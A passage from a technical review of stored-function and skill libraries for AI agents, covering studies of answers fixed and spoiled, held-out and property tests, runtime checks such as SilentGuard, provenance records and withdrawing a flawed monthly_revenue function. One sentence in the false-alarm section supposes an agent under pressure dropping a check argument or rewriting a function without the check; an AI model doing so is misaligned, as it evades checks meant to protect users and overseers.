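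These results don't isolate the effect of storing functions, because the system also splits each problem into smaller steps and checks new functions before using them. The main tests used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023 that needed far more help with calculations than current models do.

### Answers fixed and spoiled

In *TimeEvo*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted the answers that a function library corrected and the answers it made wrong. Their system answers multiple-choice questions about time series, such as a patient's temperature over time. It studies the agent's mistakes on practice questions with known answers and writes functions that supply the measurements the agent was missing. The agent first answers each new question without these functions, then sees their results and decides whether to keep or replace its answer.

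In one case, the agent had to pick which list of numbers was the Fourier transform of a series (the transform describes the series as a sum of waves). It first chose the list that looked most like a Fourier transform. A stored function then computed the transform, which matched a different list to three decimal places, and the agent changed its answer.

The libraries raised average accuracy over ten tasks by 7.2 to 8.8 points, depending on the model, and improved all 30 combinations of task and model. On two tasks with 400 test questions each, the researchers also reported both kinds of change. One task was to decide whether a series contained an anomaly, and the other was to answer questions about transformed series:

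| Task | Model | Answers fixed | Answers spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalies | GPT-5.4 mini | 33 | 19 | +14 |
| Anomalies | GPT-5.6 Terra | 77 | 22 | +55 |
| Transformed series | GPT-5.4 mini | 56 | 3 | +53 |
| Transformed series | GPT-5.6 Terra | 59 | 10 | +49 |

Overall, the libraries turned about one right answer wrong for every four wrong answers they fixed. The counts don't show whether these new errors came from a function returning a misleading number or from the agent misreading a correct one.

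The result also depended on whether the agent could reject the functions' suggestions. When the same libraries automatically replaced the agent's first answer, they corrected more wrong answers but also spoiled many more right ones. For GPT-5.4 mini on anomalies, they corrected 58 and spoiled 59, so accuracy hardly changed.

An agent that calls `monthly_revenue` usually has no answer of its own to compare with the result.

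### Skills that agents write for themselves

Agents have done much worse with skills they wrote in advance. Skills are mainly written instructions, so the results don't apply directly to stored functions. The current version of *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has 87 tasks in fields such as finance and cybersecurity. For each task, one agent read the assignment and wrote skills for that kind of work without solving the task. A fresh agent then attempted the task with those skills.

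| Agent and model | Change with self-written skills | Change with skills written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | −8.1 points | +18.2 points |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | −11.3 points | +19.7 points |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | −11.5 points | +24.8 points |

Li and colleagues give three reasons for the losses. Some agents never found the skills, some skills contained mistakes stated confidently, and writing the skills sometimes interfered with solving the task. Only the skills with mistakes resemble flawed stored functions.

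The test was also hard for self-written skills. The benchmark's reviewers rejected tasks on which skills written by people made no measurable difference, so the remaining tasks tend to need knowledge that the agent lacks and therefore can't write into a skill. The agent in the test also had no successful attempt to learn from, whereas an agent that stores a function has usually just used it to complete a task.

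Even the skills written by people lowered success on 13 of the 87 tasks, by at most 7.4 points. The harmful skills typically gave a single method and no conditions for using it. A stored function with unstated preconditions has the same weakness.

### When a stored function beats new code

A simple inequality helps to explain why the results differ so much. Suppose that an agent gets the right answer with probability $a$ if it writes new code. A stored function's assumptions hold in a share $s$ of calls. It gives the right answer with probability $r$ in those calls and a wrong answer in all the others. Using the stored function then improves accuracy if

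$$s\,r>a.$$

If new code is right 95% of the time, even a stored function with no other faults helps only if its assumptions hold in more than 95% of calls. But without a library, Sonnet 5 answered 36% of the LakeQA questions within 15 steps. At that accuracy, a stored function could give a wrong answer in more than 60% of calls and still raise the agent's accuracy.

Such a gain could still leave users worse off. Yang and colleagues note that under a tight limit, the agent often failed visibly, for instance by giving no answer. If a library turned some of these failures into correct answers and others into believable wrong ones, it would raise accuracy but also mislead users more often. None of these studies reports how many wrong answers were silent with and without a library.

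As models improve, $a$ rises, so a library of fixed quality helps less. But better models also write better functions, which raises $r$.

### The strength of the author

The clearest evidence about function authors comes from *TOOLSMITH* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The paper's agent answers questions about images using web searches and starts with eight basic tools, such as image search and text recognition. Another model studies the agent's failures and writes new tools, most of which combine the basic ones.

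With 264 tools written by GPT-5, average accuracy rose by 1.0 to 2.2 points on question sets similar to those the tools came from, and by 1.3 to 3.0 points on ten other sets. The researchers then varied the model that wrote the tools and the model that used them. The table gives the change in accuracy from the basic tools alone, first on FVQA, a set of factual questions about images, and then on MMSearch, a set of 171 search questions:

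| Author of the tools | Used by Qwen3-VL 8B | Used by Qwen3-VL 32B | Used by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | −3.0, −2.9 | −2.0, −1.8 | −1.0, −1.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | +1.0, +1.8 | +0.5, +0.6 | +0.2, +0.6 |
| GPT-5 | +3.0, +4.1 | +1.9, +1.8 | +1.1, +1.2 |

Tools written by the smallest model lowered every user's performance, while tools written by the other two models raised it. Both effects were largest for the weakest user.

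Some of these differences are tiny. GPT-5's 1.2-point loss on MMSearch amounts to two questions, and Sun and colleagues call the comparison illustrative. The six losses also aren't independent. All three users had the same tools, so a few bad tools could have lowered every score.

That is a realistic possibility, since the paper reports that losses were concentrated in a few tools that returned wrong information. In other cases, the agent already had a correct result from a basic tool but trusted a new tool's wrong output instead. The paper doesn't count these cases, so it isn't clear how much of the harm came from bad tools and how much from misplaced trust.

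EvolveTool-Bench also used a small model to write the stored functions, and nearly all of them failed every held-out input. The two studies suggest that a company shouldn't let a cheap model write functions for a stronger one to use.

### What enters the library

Storing functions without careful checks can lower an agent's scores even when a strong model writes them. Yang and colleagues compared TEAL with ISE, a method that keeps every tool that runs without an error. With Sonnet 5 and 15 steps, ISE scored 3.6 points higher than the agent without a library on KramaBench but 10.0 points lower on LakeQA.

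Much of the LakeQA loss may come from one tool, `search_file_content`. ISE kept it after one successful run on a simple search. In the test, 121 of its 126 calls timed out and used up steps that the agent needed. These were visible failures, so the result shows the harm of weak checks on which tools to store, but not of silent failure in particular.

TimeEvo normally accepts a library only if it corrects more answers than it spoils, by a large enough margin, on a separate set of questions. Without this check, GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.25 points on the anomaly task instead of gaining 16.25. The other three combinations of task and model still improved, but by less than with the check.

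Each of those runs produced a new library, so luck may explain part of the difference. In the earlier table, the same model gained a net 14 answers, only 3.5 points, with a library that had the check. The evidence for the check is therefore weaker than the gap between −1.25 and 16.25 suggests.

### How close the new task is

Functions can be useful outside the field they came from, though less so than functions written for the new field. Lu and colleagues took a library for materials science and used it for questions in chemistry and physics:

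| Library | Chemistry | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 53.5% |
| Materials science only | 56.1% | 58.5% |
| Materials science, adapted to the new field | 59.5% | 61.8% |

In ToolSmith, unfamiliar question sets mainly reduced how often the agent used the new tools. Qwen3-VL 8B used at least one of them on 41% of questions from familiar sets and 16% of questions from unfamiliar ones, and its gain fell from 2.2 points to 1.3. However, the two larger models gained more on the unfamiliar sets.

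An agent that ignores an unsuitable function avoids its errors, but a function can look suitable when it isn't. The TimeEvo paper also tested a library of 21 time-series tools that experts had prepared for another system. These tools raised average accuracy by 0.3 to 2.4 points, but with all three models they lowered accuracy on the anomaly task by 5.8 to 8.8 points, even though the library included a tool for detecting anomalies. The series in that task were very short, typically 16 measurements, and the tool may have suited longer ones.

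All these studies tested libraries soon after building them, mostly on files or questions that stayed the same. A library that helps in its first week could do harm a year later if its data changes, as the sales file did for `monthly_revenue`. None of these experiments ran long enough to test this.

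## Checks before storing a function and each time it runs

A system can check a function before storing it in the library and again each time an agent calls it. The first check can find faults in the code, but only a check at the time of the call can catch later changes to the file, the request or the machine.

### Parameters, code scans and reviews

The check that takes the least work needs no test data. A program can parse a function, which means breaking its code into parts without running it, and list every literal. For the original `monthly_revenue`, the list would contain the path, the column names and the fallback value 0.0. A reviewer can then turn the values specific to the first task into parameters. The same scan can flag broad exception handlers, lookups with a default such as `rates.get("JPY", 1.0)`, and date conversions without a format.

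A scan finds only what is in the code. `monthly_revenue` contains no year, so a list of its literals would not reveal that it mixes years. A scan also can't distinguish a harmful handler from a justified one. Making the path a parameter doesn't prevent the calling agent from passing last year's file.

ToolSmith, the system that writes tools for questions about images, combines a scan with a model's review. Sun and colleagues call the two steps gates. Gate 1 scans for dangerous code, such as commands that build and run other code, and then runs the tool once on a minimal dummy input, with a limit of ten seconds. At Gate 2, a model reads the code and gives it 0 to 5 points for each of four qualities:

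- the parameters control what the code does
- the description covers a class of questions, not a single case
- the code handles bad input
- the tool fits the problem that prompted it

To pass Gate 2, a tool needs an average score of at least 3 and no score below 1. Gate 2 rejected a tool for looking up the wind speed of any hurricane because the code contained the name of one hurricane, Ernesto, and a misspelling of it. But the thresholds could let a similar tool through. The reviewing model has instructions to score hardcoded results 0 or 1, and a tool with scores of 1, 4, 4 and 3 would pass with an average of exactly 3.

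Neither gate compares an output with a correct answer. In one comparison, GPT-5 proposed 73 tools. The system accepted 50 and skipped 23 as duplicates, so the gates apparently rejected none. When the much smaller Qwen3-VL 8B wrote the tools, the gates accepted 24 of 83, and Sun and colleagues still found logic bugs in tools that had passed.

### Held-out tests

A held-out test runs the function on new inputs and compares the results with known answers, so it can catch wrong values that a review misses. The function's author should not write the test. For `monthly_revenue`, the test author would get the description but not the code, and would write a few small files and work out the totals by hand. One file might cover two years, and that file alone would have kept the original function out of the library. Another might have a blank amount, and a third might put the day first in its dates.

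A handful of tests can still miss a common fault. If a function is wrong on a share $w$ of inputs, the chance that it passes $n$ randomly chosen tests is

$$(1-w)^n.$$

A function that is wrong 10% of the time has a 31% chance of passing 11 tests, the median number per function in EvolveTool-Bench. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes 29 tests. Testing with deliberately awkward inputs finds faults faster, but only if the test author thinks of the right ones.

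Some systems measure a function's effect on complete tasks instead. In TimeEvo, the system for questions about time series, each new function first faces up to 32 held-out questions that the agent had got wrong. It must correct at least one answer, spoil few right ones and rarely fail to run. The functions that pass form a candidate library, and the agent answers a separate set of $n$ questions with the old library and with the new one. If the new library corrects $h$ answers and spoils $m$, the main rule of Yang and colleagues requires

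$$\frac{h-m}{n}-1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{h+m}}{n}>0.$$

The second term is an allowance for luck. Three corrections and no spoiled answers are not enough, because 3 is less than $1.96\sqrt{3}\approx 3.4$.

A looser rule applies when the system builds a library in a single round, as it did in the main experiments. The net gain must be at least three questions and at least 2% of the total, and the library may turn up to 10% of the answers from right to wrong. With 100 questions, a library that corrects 13 answers and makes 10 others wrong would pass. The rule doesn't depend on whether the new errors are easy to notice.

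The whole-library test accepted one library that lowered accuracy on the final test by 1.27 points and rejected another that would have raised it by 5.00 points.

*SKILLGEN* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar comparison for skills. It writes up to eight versions of a skill, runs the agent on the same tasks with and without each version, and picks the one with the largest net gain. That version is accepted only if it fixes at least two more tasks than it breaks and the difference is at least 5% of the tasks. Accuracy rose in 50 of the 80 combinations of model and test, stayed the same in 25 and fell in 5. The check rejected one skill that would have cut a small model's score on programming problems from 25.3% to 16.0%.

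Accepted skills could still overgeneralise. One skill fixed 51 new household tasks and broke 57. Another, for predicting the yield of chemical reactions, fixed 3 of 30 tasks and broke 10, which reduced accuracy from 43.3% to 20.0%.

Luck may explain part of this. Under the system's settings, only about nine tasks could be used to choose the yield skill. Suppose a skill has no effect, but each of nine tasks has a 10% chance of changing from wrong to right and a 10% chance of changing from right to wrong. The skill would then pass about 12% of the time. With eight versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 65% if their results are independent. The system also checks up to 30 tasks that the agent had already solved, which should reject some of the versions that pass by luck.

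### Tests of general properties

A test author who doesn't know the right answer may still know something that must be true of it. For instance, the totals for the twelve months must add up to the total for the year:

$$\sum_{m=1}^{12} f(m)=\text{revenue for the year}.$$

If the file covers 2025 and 2026, the twelve results from the original `monthly_revenue` add up to two years of sales, so the function fails this test. The one-line version that always returns 120,000 also fails, unless sales that year were exactly 1,440,000.

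The test can't find errors that cancel out over the year. When an old version of pandas reads 3 April as 4 March, the sale moves to another month but stays in the same year. Every monthly total could be wrong while their sum is right. The test also misses subtotal rows if the yearly figure comes from the same file, because the subtotals double both the yearly figure and the sum of the monthly totals. A yearly figure from the company's accounts would reveal the doubling.

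Testing other properties catches other faults. Reordering the rows shouldn't change the result, but in pandas 2.0 and later, the original function returns 0.0 for one order of the two April sales and 30,000 for the other. Adding a sale from 2025 shouldn't change the total for March 2026. A program can generate thousands of random files and check properties like these on each one, without anyone working out a total by hand.

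### A second environment

A system can repeat its tests with a different operating system, time zone and version of pandas. If the results differ, at least one is wrong, even if nobody knows the correct value. This would have exposed the file-order fault in the chemistry scripts and the payment calculation that changed between pandas 2 and 3.

However, two environments can produce the same wrong answer. If the file contains a single sale, on 3 April, and the date is written with the day first, the original `monthly_revenue` returns 0 for April in every version of pandas. Testing in a second environment also can't show how a future version of a library or an outside service will behave, so the tests need repeating when either changes.

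### A safer version of monthly_revenue

The following version takes the path, year and date format as arguments, checks the data and has no exception handler:

```python
def monthly_revenue(path, year, month, date_format, expected=None):
    """Total sales for one month.

    Needs one row per sale and a single currency.
    The code does not check either of these.
    """
    if month not in range(1, 13):
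        raise ValueError(f"Month must be from 1 to 12, not {month}")
    df = pd.read_csv(path)
    dates = pd.to_datetime(df["date"], format=date_format)
    amounts = pd.to_numeric(df["amount"])
    if dates.isna().any() or amounts.isna().any():
        raise ValueError(f"Blank date or amount in {path}")
    chosen = (dates.dt.year == year) & (dates.dt.month == month)
    if not chosen.any():
        raise ValueError(f"No sales for {year}-{month:02d} in {path}")
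    total = float(amounts[chosen].sum())
    status = "ok"
    if expected and not expected[0] <= total <= expected[1]:
        status = "unusual total"
    return {"value": total, "status": status,
            "rows": int(chosen.sum()), "file": path}
```

The lines that raise a `ValueError` test preconditions. The two conversions also test preconditions, because pandas stops if a date doesn't match the format or an amount such as "1,200.00" isn't a plain number. The optional argument `expected` lets the function test its result. It gives a normal range for the total, and the function returns a different status if the total is outside that range.

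These are the results for inputs that caused trouble earlier, without an expected range:

| Request and file | Original function | New function |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, file missing | 0.0 | Stops: file not found |
| March 2025, sales worth 25,000 have no amount | 95,000 | Stops: blank amount |
| March 2026, but the file covers only 2025 | 120,000 | Stops: no sales for 2026-03 |
| March 2026, file covers both years | 270,000 | 150,000 (correct) |
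| April 2026, two sales dated with the day first | 20,000, 30,000 or 0.0, depending on the pandas version and row order | 30,000 (correct) |
| March 2025, file includes a subtotal | 240,000 | 240,000 (wrong) |
| March 2025, file includes a sale of 10,000 yen | 130,000 | 130,000 (wrong) |

The yen sale passes the checks because 10,000 is a valid amount in yen or dollars. If the file had a currency column, the function could check that every row contained "USD". Without one, no test of the amounts can show which currency they are in. The function would also accept a column that now holds amounts before tax, or a file that is missing the last week of March.

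The caller can make new mistakes too. If an agent passes the US date format for a file that puts the day first, a date such as 13/04/2026 stops the function. But if the only sale was on 3 April, written 03/04/2026, the function reads the date as 4 March. A request for March revenue then includes that sale and returns the status "ok".

An expected range of 50,000 to 200,000 would flag the 240,000 but not the 130,000. It would also flag the correct April total of 30,000.

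Sethi and colleagues found that agents respond much better to a marked failure than to an unmarked one, which is why the returned status matters. The status can still get lost when one function calls another. The old `quarterly_revenue` would now stop with an error because it calls `monthly_revenue` with only one argument. An agent that repairs it by adding up the three monthly values without reading their statuses would discard the warnings.

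### Contracts that need correcting

A contract can also be wrong. *SKILL-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that attaches contracts to written skills and revises the contracts based on experience. Each contract lists the conditions under which the skill applies, steps the agent must take, actions it must avoid, and what should be true before and after. A program checks the record of each run against the contract, then compares the result with the outcome of the task. The contract may be too loose if a run satisfies it but the task fails, or too strict if a run violates it but the task succeeds.

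Both problems occurred in tests on simulated household tasks. One contract accepted a failed run in which the agent had collected only one of two required objects, so the system added a count of distinct objects. Another contract rejected a successful run because it treated two identical actions in a row as a sign that the agent was stuck. The revised version allowed two identical actions in a row but not three, and it still rejected two-thirds of the successful runs used to test it.

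The system accepts a revised contract only if it meets three requirements on past runs. Its verdicts must match the outcomes at least as often as before, it must not reject a larger share of the successful runs, and it must not score lower on a third measure that gives equal weight to successes and failures. Without these requirements, the system made 46 revisions, 9 of which did worse on at least one measure, and the agent completed 75.0% of tasks, compared with 95.3% with them.

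Checking whether a skill suited the task also helped. The agent completed 71.9% of tasks when it chose skills by the similarity of their descriptions, 89.1% when the system also checked the conditions in the contracts, and 95.3% when a model also judged whether each skill suited the task. The agent's model was learning at the same time, so differences in training may explain some of these gaps.

Past runs are useful evidence only while the right behaviour stays the same, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. If every past run of `monthly_revenue` used a file for 2025, a contract that ignored the year would match every outcome.

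### SilentGuard and withheld results

A caller that can't see the underlying data can sometimes test a result with further queries. Dip and colleagues built this into SilentGuard, part of the software that runs an agent's tool calls. It relies mainly on invariants, relations that hold for every correct service. For counts, the number of records that meet a condition plus the number that don't must equal the count when the query omits the condition.

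Because warnings alone often failed, SilentGuard doesn't leave the decision to the agent. If a count fails the check twice, SilentGuard removes the number from the response. It then accepts only a count that has passed or the answer that the count cannot be determined. The table shows the effect when a service or its documentation was faulty:

| Test | Wrong without SilentGuard | Wrong with it | Correct without SilentGuard | Correct with it |
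|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated service, original fault types | 74.0% | 1.7% | 16.4% | 2.4% |
| Simulated service, new fault types, no agent involved | 61.1% | 24.5% | 38.9% | 19.0% |
| Public services, documentation with a wrong filter name | 89.8% | 21.3% | 3.5% | 69.5% |
| One public service, documentation with a wrong date format | 97.1% | 20.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% |

The first row gives averages for seven models with publicly available weights. Their accuracy on tasks without a fault was 84.9% with or without SilentGuard. Three GPT-5.6 models had similar results, with wrong answers falling from 70.2% to 0.5%.

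SilentGuard mostly replaced wrong answers with no answer. In the first test, 95.8% of the runs ended without a count, which protects the user from a false number but leaves the task unfinished.

For the second test, the researchers wrote six new kinds of fault after finishing the design, and ran 216 tasks. SilentGuard withheld 122 counts, of which 43 were right. The service was faulty in those 43 cases too, but the fault did not affect the answer.

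The 53 wrong counts that passed the check all came from faults that kept the invariant true. For example, if a service wrongly treats related words as matches, it does so in every query, and the counts still add up. The two-year sales file would also pass, because if an agent splits the 270,000 into sales to one customer and sales to everyone else, the two parts still add up to 270,000.

With the public services, SilentGuard used a simple precondition that compared the names in each request with the service's published list and rejected unknown ones. This check alone left 21.0% of answers wrong, about the same as the full system.

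In the date test, the name was valid and only the format was wrong, so checking names could not catch the error. SilentGuard instead repeated the query with a different date. If the count stayed the same, the service had probably ignored the date. This stopped most of the wrong answers, but hardly any agents then found the right answer.

SilentGuard can also use rules learned from past results, such as a normal range. These are less reliable. When Dip and colleagues tried a published method for learning rules on the simulated service, the rules objected to 3.5% of runs with a fault and 6.2% of runs without one. SilentGuard estimates a learned rule's false-alarm rate as

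$$\frac{1}{k+2},$$

where $k$ is the number of good results that the rule has fitted. It withholds a value only if the estimate is at most 1%, which takes 98 good results, and otherwise gives a warning. For a rule about monthly revenue, 98 results would take more than eight years to collect.

Dip and colleagues wrote down 39 predictions before their main experiments, and 26 held. Four of the 13 failed predictions concerned faults that lasted only a call or two, for which repeating every call worked better than SilentGuard. Two others failed because SilentGuard did better than predicted. The experiments covered outside services, not stored functions, so they are better evidence of the value of withholding a doubtful result than of how many flawed functions such checks would catch.

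### Shared misunderstandings and false alarms

Every test depends on someone knowing the right answer or a property of it. If the test author doesn't know that sales in Japan are in yen, no test will cover those sales.

A model that tests its own function is likely to repeat any misinterpretation in the test. If it wrongly counts cancelled orders as revenue, it will do so in both the function and the expected totals, and the function will pass. Testing with a different model is better, but the check still isn't independent, because models often make the same mistakes. Totals from an accountant, or from records that the agent didn't produce, are stronger evidence.

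Stricter checks also reject more correct runs. The new `monthly_revenue` stops if a month has no sales, so it would wrongly stop every August for a company that closes that month.

False alarms can outnumber real ones when errors are rare. Suppose that 2% of calls return a wrong value, and that a check stops 90% of the wrong results but also 5% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 calls, it stops 18 wrong results and 49 correct ones, so 73% of the alarms are false. An agent under pressure to finish its tasks could respond by leaving out the `expected` argument or writing a new function without the check.

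A function should stop when a failed precondition, such as a missing file, makes its result meaningless. An unusual total is weaker evidence of an error, so the function can return the value with a warning and let the caller investigate.

### What a proof covers

A mathematical proof about the code can cover every input, including those the tests miss. In a machine-checked proof, a program verifies every step.

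A proof covers only the stated property. A program proven never to crash with a memory error could still return 270,000 instead of 150,000.

A more useful property for `monthly_revenue` would be that, for every valid sales file $F$, year $y$ and month $m$,

$$f(F,y,m)=\sum_{\substack{i\in F\\ \mathrm{year}(i)=y,\ \mathrm{month}(i)=m}}\mathrm{amount}(i),$$

where $i$ stands for a row. A proof of this would rule out mixing years in any file, which no set of tests can do. It would have to include pandas in the proof or assume that pandas works correctly.

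The equation doesn't specify a currency, so the function would satisfy it even if the file mixed yen and dollars. A proof can also miss an error when the same model writes both the function and the statement to be proved. If the model misunderstands what the company counts as revenue, both will contain the same mistake, and the proof will succeed even though the function is wrong.

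## Tracing, repairing and withdrawing a flawed function

Some flawed functions will pass every check, and agents may use them for months before anyone notices a mistake. Correcting the code fixes later calls but not the results agents have already saved.

Suppose agents are still using the original `monthly_revenue` in June 2026, with a sales file that covers 2025 and 2026. An accountant reads a report that gives March revenue as 270,000 and knows the correct figure is 150,000. The company now has to find out what else the error affected.

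### What to record about each call

The company can trace the error only if its system saved some information each time an agent called the function. A minimum record has five parts:

| Part | Example | Use after someone finds a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Function version | `monthly_revenue`, version 1 | Finds every call to the flawed code |
| Inputs | Month 3, and the fingerprint of `sales.csv` on 3 April 2026 | Shows whether the fault affected this call |
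| Environment | pandas 3.0, Linux, New York time | Finds results that depend on one machine or library version |
| Caller | The sales-report task, which asked for March 2026 | Leads to the report and shows which year the agent wanted |
| Result | 270,000, saved in `summary.csv` | Shows which saved value to replace |

This information is the result's provenance. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if the contents change. The company also needs a copy of the file, because it can't recalculate a result from a fingerprint. Without a record of the environment, the company would have the same problem as the chemists, who could not tell which published results the file-order fault had changed.

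*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance in language-model agents, recommends linking a call's sources, arguments and output to everything that later uses the output. The example record that Kaliyev and Maryanskyy print for EvolveTool-Bench lists the functions an agent used and whether the task succeeded, but not each function's version, arguments or return value. With such a record, the company could find the tasks that used `monthly_revenue` but not the calls that went wrong.

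An agent may forget to keep records or get them wrong, so other software should write them. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes a research assistant whose software compares the working folder before and after the agent runs a script and records which files changed. This would show a new `summary.csv` but not the files the script only read, so a stored function should also log its own inputs.

If nobody kept such records, the company can try to reconstruct them from the agent's ordinary logs. *AgentTrails* (2026) presents a system that does this, but notes that no benchmark with known answers exists for measuring the quality of the reconstructed records.

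### Withdrawing monthly_revenue

With good records, the withdrawal could go as follows:

1. The company replaces the function's code with a line that raises an error and explains the fault, which stops new calls.
2. A program searches the library for functions that call `monthly_revenue`, and then for functions that call those. It finds `quarterly_revenue` and the functions for growth and for March's share of the quarter, and blocks them too. A text search for the line that selects rows by month finds copies of the faulty code.
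3. A search of the call records lists every past result that came from version 1, directly or through another function.
4. The company decides which of those results are wrong.
5. It repairs `monthly_revenue` first and then the functions that depend on it. Each function must pass its tests, including one with a two-year file, before agents can use it again.
6. The company recalculates the wrong results, replaces the saved copies and tells everyone who received them.

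For step 4, the company can run the repaired function on the saved file for each call and compare the results:

| Date of call | What the agent wanted | Saved result | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2025 | Revenue for March 2025 | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| 3 April 2026 | Revenue for March 2026 | 270,000 | 150,000 |
| 3 April 2026 | Revenue for December 2025 | 140,000 | 140,000 |
| 7 April 2026 | Revenue for the first quarter of 2026 | 740,000 | 410,000 |
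| 7 April 2026 | Growth since the first quarter of 2025 | 124% | 24% |
| 7 April 2026 | March's share of the quarter | 36.5% | 36.6% |

Two of the six results are correct and one is wrong by a tenth of a percentage point, so the company can concentrate on the remaining three.

A real audit found an even larger difference between the number of tasks that use a faulty tool and the number affected by the fault. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, traced faults in simulated tools to the scores that depended on them. One tool, which adds data to a customer's phone line, should refuse if the line is suspended, but someone had disabled that check. The benchmark's reference solutions call the tool in 1,120 tasks and never trigger the fault.

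Bellibatlu and colleagues then built a version of each of those tasks that does trigger the fault. The benchmark's scoring program accepted the faulty tool's behaviour and rejected the repaired tool. The same could happen to `monthly_revenue` if someone had saved 270,000 as the expected answer in a test. So the company has to check the tests as well as the code.

### Saved results that survive the repair

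If the company completes only the first half of step 5 and installs a correct `monthly_revenue`, the summary table still contains 270,000.

In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in agents' memories containing records, summaries, saved outputs and procedures. They deleted or corrected an item, or changed a tool it relied on, then checked how six existing memory systems handled everything derived from it. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items remained available, and at least 92% of the agents' later actions still used invalid information.

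The researchers' system first blocks the faulty item and everything derived from it. It then rebuilds what it can, releasing a rebuilt item only if it passes a check and everything it depends on has also been repaired. No affected item remained available, but that follows from the design, because the researchers gave the system a complete record of dependencies. The system would miss an unrecorded copy of the 270,000 figure in someone's email.

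Rebuilding everything can be expensive, so the system chooses the repairs that maximise

$$\sum_i (w_i-\lambda c_i)\,x_i,\qquad x_i\le x_j \text{ if } i \text{ needs } j.$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if the system repairs item $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, $w_i$ is the item's value, $c_i$ is the cost of repairing it, and $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters. Under the condition, the system can repair the growth figure only if it also repairs the quarterly total. In tests on records of tool use, choosing repairs this way restored 45.1% of the potentially repairable items after a correction, compared with 48.8% when the system attempted every repair, and did so at 57% of the cost. More than half of these items stayed blocked either way, which is inconvenient but visible.

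*PACMI* (2026) offers a less drastic approach. It labels each memory as active, superseded, in need of verification, or kept only for questions about the past. The 270,000 would be superseded, and a budget based on it would need verification. But agents can still use a memory that needs verification, only with less weight, which makes little sense for a budget built on a wrong total. Once the company has confirmed the fault, it should block the budget until someone has checked it.

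Some results are also harder to rebuild than others. *MemShift* (2026) points out that software build systems, which update a program when its source files change, can rely on the same input producing the same output. Recalculating a monthly total is just as predictable, but an agent rewriting a budget may make different choices the second time, so a person has to review the new version.

### Maintenance based on task outcomes

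Tracing, repairing and withdrawing a flawed function can begin only when someone discovers the fault. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, finds that most skill libraries don't retest a stored procedure before an agent uses it. Several newer systems maintain their libraries, but they often rely on whether tasks succeeded.

The system that Song and colleagues built, SkillOps, looks for faults that appear only at the level of the library. Two functions may each work alone but fail together because one returns a format that the other can't read. Near-copies can also crowd out a better function in a search. SkillOps gives each skill five scores:

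- how often agents used it successfully
- how many near-copies it has
- whether its output fits the skills that use it
- how often it fails
- whether it has a check on its result

It then merges or removes duplicates, repairs skills, and adds missing checks and format converters.

On simulated household tasks, its agent succeeded 79.5% of the time with this maintenance and 71.9% without it. Seven other agents gained between 0 and 2.9 percentage points from the cleaned library. One pass over 2,000 skills cost about a quarter of a cent, largely because the released version follows simple rules. For example, it repairs a skill by copying missing files from a near-copy, so it couldn't correct a wrong calculation. The popular `monthly_revenue` would score well on use and failures, and only the lack of a check on its result would draw attention to it.

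Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Library Drift*, argue that libraries decline if they keep growing and never retire anything. Their system writes short instructions to help Claude Opus 4.7 with hard programming problems. It keeps at most 50 skills, and scores each one by

$$\hat c=\frac{\text{successes}-\text{failures}}{\text{uses}}.$$

The method retires a skill if its score is −0.10 or lower after 100 uses. The model's success rate on 40 held-out problems rose from 25.8% at the start to 58.4% in the last ten of 100 rounds.

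In a harsher version, the system could retire a skill after 20 uses if its score was zero or lower. Only two skills survived, and performance fell by 1.9 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to judging skills on too few uses. That is plausible, but they changed the score threshold at the same time, and 1.9 points is less than one problem out of 40. Doubling the limit to 100 skills hardly changed the average gain, though results varied more between runs. They didn't test a library with no limit and no retirement, so the experiment is better evidence that a managed library can help than that growth alone does harm.

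The score also does not account for how hard the problems are. A skill that raised success from 26% to 44% would score −0.12, and the system would retire it. By contrast, `monthly_revenue` from the earlier example, with 100 correct results and 20 wrong ones, would score 0.67 even if agents noticed every error, and 0.90 if they noticed only six.

After a failed task, the Minecraft system built by Shi and colleagues follows the record of calls from the main function down to the functions it used, and then edits the lowest functions first. With GPT-5-mini, 57% of repair episodes changed more than one function. To avoid damaging reliable code, the system updates a function only with probability

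$$P=0.9\,\sigma\big(5(0.6-V)\big)+0.1,\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $V$ is its estimated success rate minus an allowance for uncertainty. A new function with $V=0$ has a 96% chance of an update, and one with $V=1$ has a 21% chance. The rule made learning more stable in Minecraft. But a silently flawed function can also build up a high $V$, and it would then take about five noticed failures, on average, before the system changed it.

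The system also restructures its library, for instance by merging functions. It rejected 31% of 139 proposed changes before applying them. After each change, it checks three recent tasks and reverses the change if the success rate has dropped by more than 20%, so one extra failure is enough. But a change that made a function wrong in one use out of ten would have a 73% chance of causing no failure in three tasks. The system reversed changes in 3.1% of rounds with GPT-5-mini and 6.7% with a weaker model.

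These systems can learn from task outcomes because their benchmarks show whether the agent succeeded. Without such a check, an office may count a report with the wrong revenue figure as a success.

### Maintenance based on correct answers

A system that compares results with known answers can find a fault that no user has noticed. *SkillCommit* (He and Yang, 2026) uses this approach for written skills. When an agent fails a problem, a model that can see the correct answer writes a correction, and the system keeps it if the agent then solves the problem. The system may later combine several corrections into a broader skill, which it keeps only if the agent can use it to solve every original problem again.

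In one case, the system tried to extend a skill about basketball salary rules to seven problems. Its three drafts solved five, six and four of them. The system limited the second draft to the six problems it had solved and tested it again. The draft solved all six, so the system stored it as a separate skill and left the older one unchanged. The agent answered 32 of 45 new questions correctly with this final test for combined skills, 22 without it, and 13 with no skills.

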